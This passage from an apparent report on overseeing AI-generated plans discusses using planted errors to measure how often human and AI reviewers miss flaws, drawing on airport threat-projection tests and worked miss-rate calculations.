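| 20 | 13 | 12 |

With 20 hard defects, the typical estimate implies that about one defect remains, but about 18 do. A high estimate is therefore a good reason to review a plan again, but a low one is weak evidence that the plan is sound. El-Emam and Laitenberger still found that the best version of the method led to better decisions about whether to hold a second inspection than the usual practice of never holding one.

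Planted errors can show whether two reviewers tend to miss the same flaws. If each reviewer misses 40% of the planted errors and their misses are independent, both will miss the same error about 16% of the time. If 30% of the errors get past both reviewers, their misses overlap heavily, and an estimate that assumes independence will be too low.

### Whether planted errors can stand in for real ones

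Planted errors may be easier to catch than an AI system's real mistakes, as projected threats seem to be at airports. The person who plants the errors largely controls how hard they are to catch, so a company could get a flatteringly low miss rate by planting blatant ones. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) planted errors of graded severity in scientific papers, and almost every AI reviewer caught more of the blatant errors than of the subtle ones.

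The best remedy is to replay errors that the AI system has actually made, including some that reviewers approved and that were discovered only later. Using only near misses would make the test too easy, because somebody caught each one. The company should also report results separately by type and difficulty of flaw. If the planted errors are still easier to spot than real ones, the measured miss rate will be too low, but comparing miss rates can show which reviewers or working arrangements do better, as the airport scores did.

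Planting errors also makes flaws more common, and people miss a smaller share of targets when targets are common. An engineer with a sensitivity of 2 who uses the best criterion for a 4% flaw rate and the costs above misses 16% of flaws. If planted errors double the flaw rate to 8% and the engineer adjusts fully, the miss rate falls to 9% and the false alarm rate rises from 16% to 26%. With only one planted error per 100 steps, the miss rate falls only to 13%, but collecting 30 planted errors at that pace takes 3,000 steps, or 75 plans of 40 steps each.

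Airports accept this effect and even want it, since projected threats keep screeners alert. A company that plants errors permanently can accept it too, because the measured miss rate will then reflect its reviewers' normal working conditions. The rate will no longer apply if the company stops planting errors. A short trial is more misleading. Pistillo and colleagues think such tests probably overstate real detection because people behave differently when they suspect a test.

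Feedback can mislead reviewers. Buser and colleagues note that a screener who learns that no fictional threat is present may wrongly assume that the bag is safe. Similarly, a plan reviewer who questions a step and reads "no planted error here" could approve a real flaw, so the software should instead ask the reviewer to check the step properly.

Planted errors can't test whether reviewers catch flaws that no one knows how to recognise, because no one can plant such flaws. A company can plant a flaw that its own reviewers won't recognise, as long as someone else does. For example, a pharmacist could plant the wrong drug code in the hospital's plan. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, and all the AI reviewers missed the same seven. The seven were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted, and they counted as misses only because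 there was a record of the deletions.

Such flaws matter most when the measured miss rate is low. Suppose they make up a tenth of an AI system's real flaws, and reviewers always miss them. A measured miss rate of 0.40 then corresponds to a true rate of 0.46, but a measured rate of 0.05 corresponds to 0.145, nearly three times as high. The tenth is a hypothetical figure, and the hospital can't measure the real share by planting errors. It would have to look for those flaws in trial runs on a copy of its records and in problems that arise after the migration.
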